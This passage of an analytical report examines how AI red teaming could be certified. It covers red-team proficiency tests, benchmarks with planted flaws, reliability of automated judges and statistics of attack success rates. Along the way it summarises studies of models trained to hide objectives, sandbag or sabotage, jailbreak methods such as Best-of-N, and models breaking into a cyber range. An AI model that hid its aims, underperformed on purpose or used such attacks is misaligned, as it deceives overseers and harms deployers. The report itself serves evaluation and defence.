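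Supporters can answer that a scheme can check whether an exercise followed its plan and whether the report discloses enough for others to judge it, without guaranteeing safety or defining perfect red teaming. Feffer and colleagues themselves want more top-down guidance and requirements. They want every report to cover, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met its stated goals, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. An assessor could check all four today. Companies experienced in red teaming also asked NIST for concrete guidance, and Google complained that people often use the term as a "catch-all".

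Even modest reporting requirements would improve on current practice. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Kaur proposes a template with more than 20 entries, including the unit of trial and the strongest claim the result supports. But a poor exercise can still pass if its report is honest. An insurer with expert staff could see from the details that the exercise was poor, but most of the bank's customers couldn't. Whether a certification mark would mislead them is a separate empirical question.

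To keep criteria from becoming outdated, Brundage and colleagues recommend setting durable goals and letting practices change with the technology. They would also attach conditions to each audit finding so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. AIUC-1 already undergoes quarterly review, and OWASP labels its criteria for buyers version 1.0. But when criteria are revised, a buyer can't easily compare an agent that passed under the first edition with one that passed under the third, and comparison was one of the things CSET hoped better red teaming would allow.

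Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies already advertise their red teaming and buyers have to decide what to believe. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". Many of them work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI and could gain from more auditing, but the problem they describe is real. CSET adds that secrecy about private exercises holds back the development of good practice. If so, the field could take a long time to mature without assessors, who would see many exercises and be well placed to learn what works.

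A sceptic can accept most of this and still object to certification. The bank could publish the number of trials, the team's access and the list of repairs without a certificate. An assessor could check those facts under agreed-upon procedures and give no overall opinion. That seems a sensible compromise for a practice this unsettled, though it leaves more of the judgement to the reader.

### Which schemes each objection affects

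The immaturity of red teaming affects every scheme, because even an exam for individual testers requires agreement on what they should know. This problem is most serious when certifying systems, because someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. A verifier who confirms only narrow claims, such as how many times an AI agent made the same payment twice, needs less agreement.

Every certification scheme also risks giving false comfort, because readers can misunderstand any mark. The risk is probably greatest for a badge beside a chat window and smallest for a detailed statement sent only to an insurer.

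The other objections depend on how the scheme is designed. Outdated criteria are mainly a problem for schemes that prescribe attacks or methods, and much less of one for embedded assessors who choose their own. The objection about testing only the model applies to schemes with a narrow scope. Loss of candour is a risk when an outsider will judge a particular exercise or system. Accrediting the firm instead avoids most of that risk, unless the accreditor samples reports. The RAND Europe workshop's objection applies only when a law, or a customer too important to refuse, makes red teaming the centre of a company's obligations.

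## Whether a red team's competence can be measured

Sceptics would have less reason to object to certificates if a red team's competence could be measured. The criteria imagined for the bank relied on CVs, client references and conversations in which testers explained their own attacks. A more direct check would be to have the four testers attack a system with known flaws, and to count how many they find.

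### Credentials and track records

A credential shows that a person once met the issuer's requirements. Passing a written exam is evidence of knowledge, and passing one that requires breaking into a practice system is also evidence of skill, at least on similar systems.

Track records come from real work, but they depend on both the team's skill and the weakness of its clients' systems. A team that averages 15 findings per exercise may be no better than one that averages five against better-defended systems. Past clients can tell the bank whether a team was punctual and wrote clearly, but they can rarely say what it missed. CREST and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation both consider this general kind of evidence when they accredit firms.

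The background a tester needs also depends on the system being tested. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural sciences and cybersecurity when it recruited outside testers for GPT-4. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. A chemist with an excellent record of testing GPT-4 might be of little use in testing an AI agent that handles refunds.

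### Proficiency tests

Laboratories have long taken proficiency tests, in which an organiser typically sends the same material to many laboratories, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and compares their results. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 requires organisers to be competent and impartial, to give participants equivalent material and to guard against collusion.

Organisers often express a result as a z-score, which is the participant's result minus the accepted value, divided by a standard deviation chosen for the test. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or above, or −3 or below, is unsatisfactory. For red teams, an organiser could count the flaws each team found. If the accepted value was the teams' average of six flaws, and the standard deviation was 1.5, a team that found only one would score (1 − 6)/1.5, or about −3.3, which is unsatisfactory.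 But if all the teams were poor, an average team would still pass. A certificate of competence therefore needs a fixed pass mark, such as finding eight flaws out of ten.

The payment-card industry already requires some security firms to pass a test of competence. Many businesses that handle card data need an approved scanning vendor to check their internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities every three months. To gain approval from the PCI Security Standards Council, and to renew it each year, a vendor must scan a network that the council has prepared and report what it finds. The council knows what is wrong with the network, so it can see what the vendor missed.

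This precedent only partly fits AI red teaming. A scanning vendor uses a largely automated tool to look for known types of vulnerability, and a prepared network can contain a reasonable sample of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to get an AI refund agent to issue the same refund twice. A scanning tool will also work in much the same way on a client's network a month after the test, but a red team may perform worse by then if its best attacker has left.

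Small tests also give imprecise results. Suppose an organiser plants ten flaws in a copy of the refund agent and the bank's team finds eight. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of such flaws that the team would find in the long run:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 10 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the team might find half of such flaws or nearly all of them. Finding 40 out of 50 would narrow the interval to 67–89%, but somebody would have to invent and plant 50 flaws.

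A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore give the wrong result for many teams. A team that finds 80% of such flaws in the long run would fail 32% of the time, and one that finds 60% would pass 17% of the time. These figures assume that each flaw is a separate challenge. If five of the ten can be found with the same trick, the test effectively contains far fewer than ten challenges.

### Models with planted flaws

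AI researchers have run several tests with known answers, mostly to compare methods of investigation rather than to certify investigators. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models (the models that score an AI's answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. In this "auditing game", run by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. Because only one team had such limited access, the result doesn't show whether it failed for lack of skill or lack of access.

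A technique that works on one model may fail on a near copy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the auditing game's model, which has a hidden objective, from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Two unusual ways of prompting had revealed information about the original model's biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the finished replica, both rates fell almost to zero. A team that relied on those techniques could have passed a test on the original and failed one on the replica, although the hidden objective was nominally the same.

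The 2025 game had no harmless models, so it couldn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed how capable they were, and three harmless ones. They gave some of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A separate group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the models apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase, when the rules let it train the models, it spent up to 80 more person-hours and got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

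A similar test at Anthropic had the opposite result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an automated auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. The gap between five out of five and one out of five is probably due more to the difficulty of the tests than to the skill of the investigators. A certificate that gave only the score would not show how difficult the test was.

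Automated investigators make larger tests practical. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a Wilson interval of 40% to 89% for its long-run rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with 14 planted behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

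The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and the best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. The method used to plant the flaws mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

An overall score can also hide what an investigator is good at. When the investigator could read conversations between the target and an auditing program called Petri, it noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it noticed a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Although its overall success rate fell slightly, a bank worried about an agent giving in too easily to customers would still have preferred the version with Petri.

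The scoring in *AuditBench* would need changes before anyone used it to certify a red team. It would have to penalize wrong guesses, because a team that gave the bank ten guesses for every real flaw would waste the time of the bank's engineers. The models may also have problems that nobody planted, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, and an investigator who found one would get no credit for it.

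### Tests on working applications

Most of those models had odd habits or hidden aims, but the bank needs a team that can make an application misuse its tools. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, provides a benchmark for this, with 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an online shop and a banking assistant. For each scenario, a program checks the application's own records, for example to see whether a payment went out, instead of relying on the attacker's claim of success.

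They tested four automated red-teaming services, each with three attempts at every scenario.

| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios in which it succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

With partial credit for partial leaks, Dreadnode scored from 8.5 to 12.5 out of 46 across the three rounds. PyRIT scored higher than Dreadnode in two rounds and lower in the third, so a scheme that ran the test once could have ranked either one first.

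No service succeeded in any of the 24 runs against the banking assistant, or in 12 attempts to get an unauthorised refund through the shop. That could reflect good defences or weak attackers. Zhou and colleagues treat a failure only as evidence that the service didn't demonstrate an attack under the test conditions. The tests allowed at most ten messages in a conversation, or a single piece of planted text, and a patient attacker would have more chances. The applications also ran on small models from 2025, so the success rates may not apply to agents built on current models.

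A benchmark can avoid this ambiguity by using flaws that people have already exploited. *AgentXploit-Bench*, from *AgentXploit* (2026), contains 72 real flaws from 12 software projects, publicly disclosed between 2023 and 2025. The auditor gets the vulnerable code but not the description of the flaw. The organiser also does not have to guess what a natural mistake looks like, though an attacker may have read about the flaws before the test.

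### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Even without planted flaws, the bank could get a rough estimate of how many flaws the first team missed. It would leave that team's findings unrepaired, hire a second team and check what share of the second team's findings the first team had also found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this use of the Lincoln index in software testing. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back and check what share of a second catch is marked.

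Suppose the second team reports 15 findings, of which 10 also appear among the first team's 20. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 30:

(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of the estimated 30 flaws, so about five remain that neither has found. The first team detected an estimated 67% of the flaws (20 out of 30) and the second 50% (15 out of 30). Duplicate findings distort these estimates. The verifier discovered that two of the first team's findings were the same flaw, which reduces that team's count to 19 and the estimated total to 28.5.

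The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams are likely to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, the agent might have 10 easy flaws that any team would find and 100 hard ones. If the first team found 10 of the hard flaws at random and the second found 5, there is a 58% chance that they would have no hard flaws in common. Their reports would then match the numbers above. The bank would believe that five flaws remained when the true figure was 85, and the first team's real detection rate would be 18%, not 67%.

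GreyZone's results allow a small check of estimates based on overlap. PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded in 15 scenarios, with 13 in common, which gives an estimate of about 17.3 vulnerable scenarios. Together they had found 17, so by that estimate almost none remained. But Promptfoo succeeded in an 18th scenario, and nobody knows how many of the other 28 a better attacker could exploit. All four services used GPT models to write their attacks, so they may well miss the same vulnerabilities.

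The estimate may also be too high if the bank asks the second team to try different methods, because the teams' findings will then overlap less. If the teams work in similar ways, the result is best treated as a minimum. Both teams must attack the same version of the agent.

### Instructions and access

A team's results also depend on what the client tells it to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, from November 2026, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which they differed, such as the length of the instructions and the attackers' expertise. Its researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions that named different risks in more or less detail. They gave these versions to one AI attacker, which they tested against five models. Of 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

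| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% for low, 16.1% for medium, 17.3% for high |

The attacker was the same throughout, so none of these differences came from skill. A typical change in the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

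The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The researchers deliberately varied the detail about the risk, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. One AI model judged every attack, and none of the attackers were people. The main patterns recurred when a more advanced model did the attacking. People may react differently, since an explicit definition of harm could help a confused human tester even if it makes an AI attacker more cautious.

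Every team in a proficiency test should therefore get the same instructions, and these should resemble what clients normally provide. Otherwise a team could appear to improve just because its brief included a few more examples. The same applies to how teams access the system. Ahmad and colleagues explain that direct access through a programming interface allows automated testing, while the finished product's interface is closer to what users experience. The bank's team might do well in a test that allowed thousands of automated messages but much worse through the customer chat.

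### Experts, crowds and programs

Comparing people with programs is difficult for similar reasons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human attackers in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. The average attempt may therefore be a poor measure of the best people's skill. Programs also make far more attempts, often by orders of magnitude. A program that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts looks worse than a person who succeeds once in 20, but it may succeed sooner and for less money.

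On most of the challenges in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones. They did best on tasks that called for systematic search or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required creative reasoning. If the more skilled attackers were also more likely to automate, their skill explains part of the advantage.

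A label such as "expert" or "crowd" is a poor substitute for testing a red teamer's competence, because expertise can change. Paid crowdworkers often start with less expertise but can build up knowledge of a field, according to Zhang and Suh (2025) in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. They argue that automation should make people better at red teaming instead of merely faster, and that relying on it too heavily can weaken testers' control over their own work.

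*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) favours automation for its speed, consistency and scale, but warns against comparing attack success rates alone. The rate can change from one session to the next, and a program that scores well on general prompts might lack the banking knowledge, such as how refunds work, needed to test a banking chatbot.

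A better test would score more than the number of successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures: how many distinct, confirmed flaws an attacker finds per unit of time, how many categories of threat those flaws cover, how severe they are, how often they recur, how much they differ from known attacks, and how many reports are false alarms. These measures would let the bank distinguish a team that found three new ways to steal money from one that found ten versions of a known attack.

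Most red teams now combine people and programs, so a proficiency test should let them use their usual tools. The score would then apply to that combination. If a firm replaced its attack model a month later, its score would be partly out of date even if its staff had not changed.

### A specification for elite teams

Some systems need to be tested by better attackers than a bank would normally hire. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues call for specifications for elite red teams that would test AI companies' defences against theft and sabotage. Experts consulted for the agenda ranked this as its second most cost-effective priority. According to the agenda, commercial teams can generally imitate persistent criminals and some leading hacking groups, but none can fully imitate a well-resourced state.

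The proposed specifications would match each team to the attacker it imitates. They would set the team's expertise, size, budget and time, with time measured in person-years for the hardest cases. They would also define what the team may do, such as deploy malware, deceive staff or enter buildings. To make up for the shortage of people with state-level skills, a client might give the team advantages such as an insider's login details or full knowledge of the system. Other rules would set deadlines for repairs, perhaps two weeks for urgent flaws, and require a retest afterwards.

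Much of this describes what a team needs rather than how well it performs. Specifying those needs is sensible when few people could design a realistic test, because a team with too little time or too many restrictions will fail whatever its skill. But such a specification could reward an expensive team that isn't very good. The agenda also suggests rewarding thorough discovery, which would help only if the client could recognise thoroughness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations.

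The bank could use the same approach on a smaller scale. If it mainly fears organised fraudsters, it could specify two people with experience of payment fraud, a month of access and permission to open fake customer accounts. A ten-day exercise by four general penetration testers would not meet that specification, even if they all had excellent certificates.

### What a score can certify

A benchmark can support a certificate that named people, with particular tools, instructions and time, found a certain share of a known set of flaws. It can't show that they would find other kinds of flaw or work as hard for a paying client. To test their effort, an organiser could pose as an ordinary client and hire the team to attack a system with planted flaws.

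*VAST* (2026) warns that an AI attacker can repeat a known solution from public write-ups. Changing the names and setting of a task may make a benchmark look more varied without requiring any new skill. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how far an attacker got. The paper's own audit led to the withdrawal of seven topics, because a working attack on a test system doesn't prove that the system reproduces the flaw it is meant to represent.

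Human teams can't retake a test once they know the answers, so an organiser could plant new flaws every year and release the old ones for practice. This would also keep the test up to date as attacks change. To compare results between years, the organiser could keep a few flaws secret and reuse them with teams that hadn't seen them.

It is still unclear whether a high score predicts good work on real systems. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether assessments of AI security identify real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors agree, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. A suitable study of red teams might give 20 teams the same proficiency test, then have each team attack frozen copies of several real applications with equal time and access. The organisers would combine all the confirmed flaws, add any discovered later, and calculate the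 share each team had found.

Buyers could reasonably rely on the test scores if high-scoring teams also found more of the real flaws in several kinds of application. Twenty teams might be too few to show this. With that number, a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and real flaws found would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which ranges from almost no relationship to a strong one. The study should also record the teams' qualifications and experience, because the test isn't worth paying for if it predicts no better than a CV does.

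If the ranking changed with every new application, the scores would measure little beyond performance on the benchmark. *AuditBench* gives some reason to expect such changes, at least for automated investigators. On its hardest group of models, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with ordinary chat, including some tools that had helped a great deal on easier models.

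## Whether findings are valid and repeatable

A red team with an excellent test score can still report a failure that didn't happen. Before confirming a report that a bank's agent paid the same refund twice, a verifier has to establish whether it did and whether it would do so again. The verifier also has to check that the second payment counts as the harm the report claims, which it might not if the bank lets the agent make small goodwill payments. Finally, the verifier has to judge whether the trick matters in real use, where a thief would need a genuine account and the bank's accountants might recover the money the next morning.

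A finding can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a chatbot may reliably give testers instructions for forging bank cards, but the instructions may not work, which would make them of little use to a criminal.

### What happened, and whether it counts

The best evidence that an attack succeeded is a record of its effect. A chat log in which an agent writes "I have refunded you again" doesn't prove that any money left the bank, so an assessor would need to check the ledger.

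Automated judges sometimes count an attack as successful when it didn't have the required effect. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents, people checked samples of two judges' verdicts against records of what the agents had done. They agreed with 94% of one judge's sampled verdicts and 98% of the other's, and every disagreement was over a false success of this kind. Half of the sampled verdicts were successes, so about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were false.

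Deciding whether a real failure counts as the harm claimed requires a definition of that harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research, examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts. The prompts' creators had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. But of the ten political prompts, only one asked for something that clearly broke the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A prompt in another category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The models did answer these prompts, but most of the political answers were doubtful evidence of the harm claimed.

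Giving a model judge the client's own rules may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that such judges mostly apply their built-in standard of safety, even when their instructions set a different policy. If the bank allows goodwill refunds of up to £20, it can't assume a judge will apply that limit just because it is in the prompt.

A judge may also correctly flag a failure that never reaches the final report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied ordinary quality checks, rather than red teaming, of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge could score only how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. Over 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, and scored 113 of them under brand voice. None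 of the conversations failed the test, because the automatic pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores. For the refund agent, a verifier should therefore trace how a judge's notes become a published result.

Whether a failure would matter in real use depends partly on the client's business. The bank's engineers can say whether a nightly check would have caught the second refund, and whether real customers have the same access as the testers. It also depends on how the test defines success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote wouldn't run. That definition is sensible for studying whether a model's safety training failed, but much less useful for judging danger.

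### How many reruns are enough

Because an AI agent's responses vary, a single success doesn't show how often an attack works. The bank requires a failure to recur in at least four of five attempts. A failure that happens 80% of the time would meet that requirement in 74% of cases, and one that happens half the time would meet it in 19%. The postcode leak recurred in two of five attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77% for its long-run rate by Wilson's formula.

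Unsuccessful reruns of an attack are weak evidence that the reported failure was false. An attack that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of not working in any of ten reruns. The verifier would need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the original transcript and ledger entry are sound, the verifier should describe the failure as rare instead of rejecting it.

Each rerun also has to start from the same conditions. The payment software might treat an account differently after a double refund, so the verifier needs a fresh account each time. The verifier also needs to use the same model, instructions and settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.

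### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Although an attack success rate is nominally a share of attempts, many studies calculate a share of goals instead, and count a goal as successful if any one of many attempts at it worked. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). A red team could therefore report a success rate of 1% or 63% for the same attack on the same agent, depending on whether it counted each attempt separately or counted any success within 100 attempts.

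Unequal numbers of attempts have affected published results. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks in which one, Generation Exploitation, had a reported success rate of 89% and the other had 31%. Generation Exploitation had produced 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the other jailbreak had produced a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

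The Microsoft researchers then sent each of the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, their judge counted at least one response as a success. In the original study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model and many had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it does better than sending the unmodified prompt 50 times.

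The choice of prompts causes a similar problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing those two models, but a bank choosing between Astra and another company's model couldn't compare 91.5% directly with the other company's figure, which would probably come from different requests.

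Changing the judge can greatly change the result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five AI models judge the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro marked 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 20.0%. A different judge can even reverse which of two models appears safer. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

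### How often judges are wrong

Studies differ widely on how reliable automated judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly marked 5.8% of unsuccessful attacks as successes. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Judges that gave a single overall verdict generally did worse.

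In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges performed only slightly better than chance. On one target model, one of the judges scored a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of the gap may come from the responses each study used, though the studies also tested mostly different judges. Mu's first set included outright refusals, which are usually easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. A red team that reports its judge as "92% accurate" should therefore say what kinds of responses it used to measure that accuracy.

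Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false findings. Mu's second set contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people considered 73 of them successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the set. Its other scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, of which only 55 were real successes, and missed 18. Its overall success rate was close to the human one, 26% against 22%, because the missed successes partly offset the false ones. But more than a third of the successes it reported were false. For the bank, these false successes are a more serious problem than the error in the overall rate, because its report lists individual findings that engineers will spend time repairing.

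Simple rules can be worse than model judges. *PandaGuard* (2025) tested a judge that mainly looks for refusal phrases. This judge produced higher attack success rates than three model judges did, and its agreement with them was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some attacks also exploit a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N makes many small random changes to a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. With up to 10,000 tries, it has many chances to produce a harmless response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

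A panel of judges may help, but agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. *A Red-Team Study* counted a jailbreak only if at least four of its five judges called the response harmful, so no single judge could decide the result. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. A verifier should have people read some of the cases on which the judges agree, as well as the disputed ones.

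A comparison between two systems can mislead if the judge makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each system. If the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one system and raise false alarms on the other, the reported rates could be 46% and 60%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) therefore reports missed harms separately from false alarms, and checks how both change with the style of the response.

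*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested attacks that combine text with images under four conditions. To check the comparison, a person relabelled 250 responses drawn from all four and agreed with the judge on only 80% of them. Using the human labels changed the estimated success rates by between 2 and 7 percentage points but didn't reverse any of the main comparisons. The judge was therefore good enough for ranking the conditions, though probably not for deciding whether a particular response was harmful.

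### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the red team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the overall rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it correctly marks as unsuccessful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

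Suppose a judge marks 12% of attempts on the refund agent as successful, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

Out of 1,000 attempts, about 82 would really have succeeded. The judge would have flagged 74 of those and 46 of the 918 unsuccessful attempts, for a total of 120. The correction can't show which of the 120 flagged attempts actually failed, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find out.

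The corrected success rate is also very sensitive to errors in the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose the judge was checked on 100 unsuccessful attempts and marked 95 of them correctly. By Wilson's formula, its true specificity could be between about 89% and 98%. The corrected success rate would be about 1% at the low end of that range and about 11% at the high end. A red team that reports only "8.2%", without the range from 1% to 11%, greatly overstates the precision of its result.

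*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator approaches zero. Reusing one set of error rates for several target models also assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. If the bank replaces the model behind its agent, the red team should check the judge again.

### When an exercise finds nothing

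Kaur's calculation for clean tests also applies to the refund agent. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is just under 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

Even after 300 clean attempts, the bank can't rule out a thief with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 100 attempts, such a thief would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as calculated above.

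The bound also assumes that the judge would have caught any success. If it catches 90% of them, the bound rises to about 1.1%. If it catches only 22%, the bound rises to about 4.5%. A catch rate of 22% is realistic for some automated checks. The food-ordering agent's pass-or-fail check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations. In another batch of 100, it flagged nothing, although people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

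The correction formula doesn't work when the judge reports no failures. For a judge with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%, it gives a true failure rate of about −6%, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reading of zero can't be corrected at all. Such a reading can occur because the system never fails or because the judge misses every failure.

People can read a sample of the attempts that the judge marked as unsuccessful, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the judge had missed 13 successes among the 300 attempts. A verifier who read 60 transcripts chosen at random would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of the 13. Reading all 300 would be safer, and is probably practical if the conversations are short.

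### Attackers who learn

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time. Real attackers break both assumptions. A thief who learns that the agent rejects handwritten approval notes will send a typed one next, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The bank can make later attempts less likely to succeed by locking an account after three suspicious messages.

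Some messages are also more likely to work than others. A 1% average could mean that every message has a 1% chance of working, or that one message in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, a thief who sends the same randomly chosen message 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries all 100 messages is certain to succeed. The Microsoft researchers saw a milder form of this when they raised the temperature of two Llama models. The average chance of success on a single attempt stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more prompts had some chance of working.

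A recent cyber test is a more dramatic example of learning. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported results from the UK AI Security Institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for testing attackers. The institute hadn't deliberately planted a way in, and it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the two models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Kaur's method would count each run as a single trial, however many commands it contains.

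GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. More failed runs by Sol would have narrowed the estimate of its success rate without showing what Astra could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that even Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompts. A clean report on the refund agent also applies only to a particular attacker with a particular budget, so a bound such as 1% can't be assumed to hold for a better attacker.

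### Faults in the test

AISI also disclosed a mistake in the Zero Energy test. The models were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, but a router configuration error let them disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI compared their position to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

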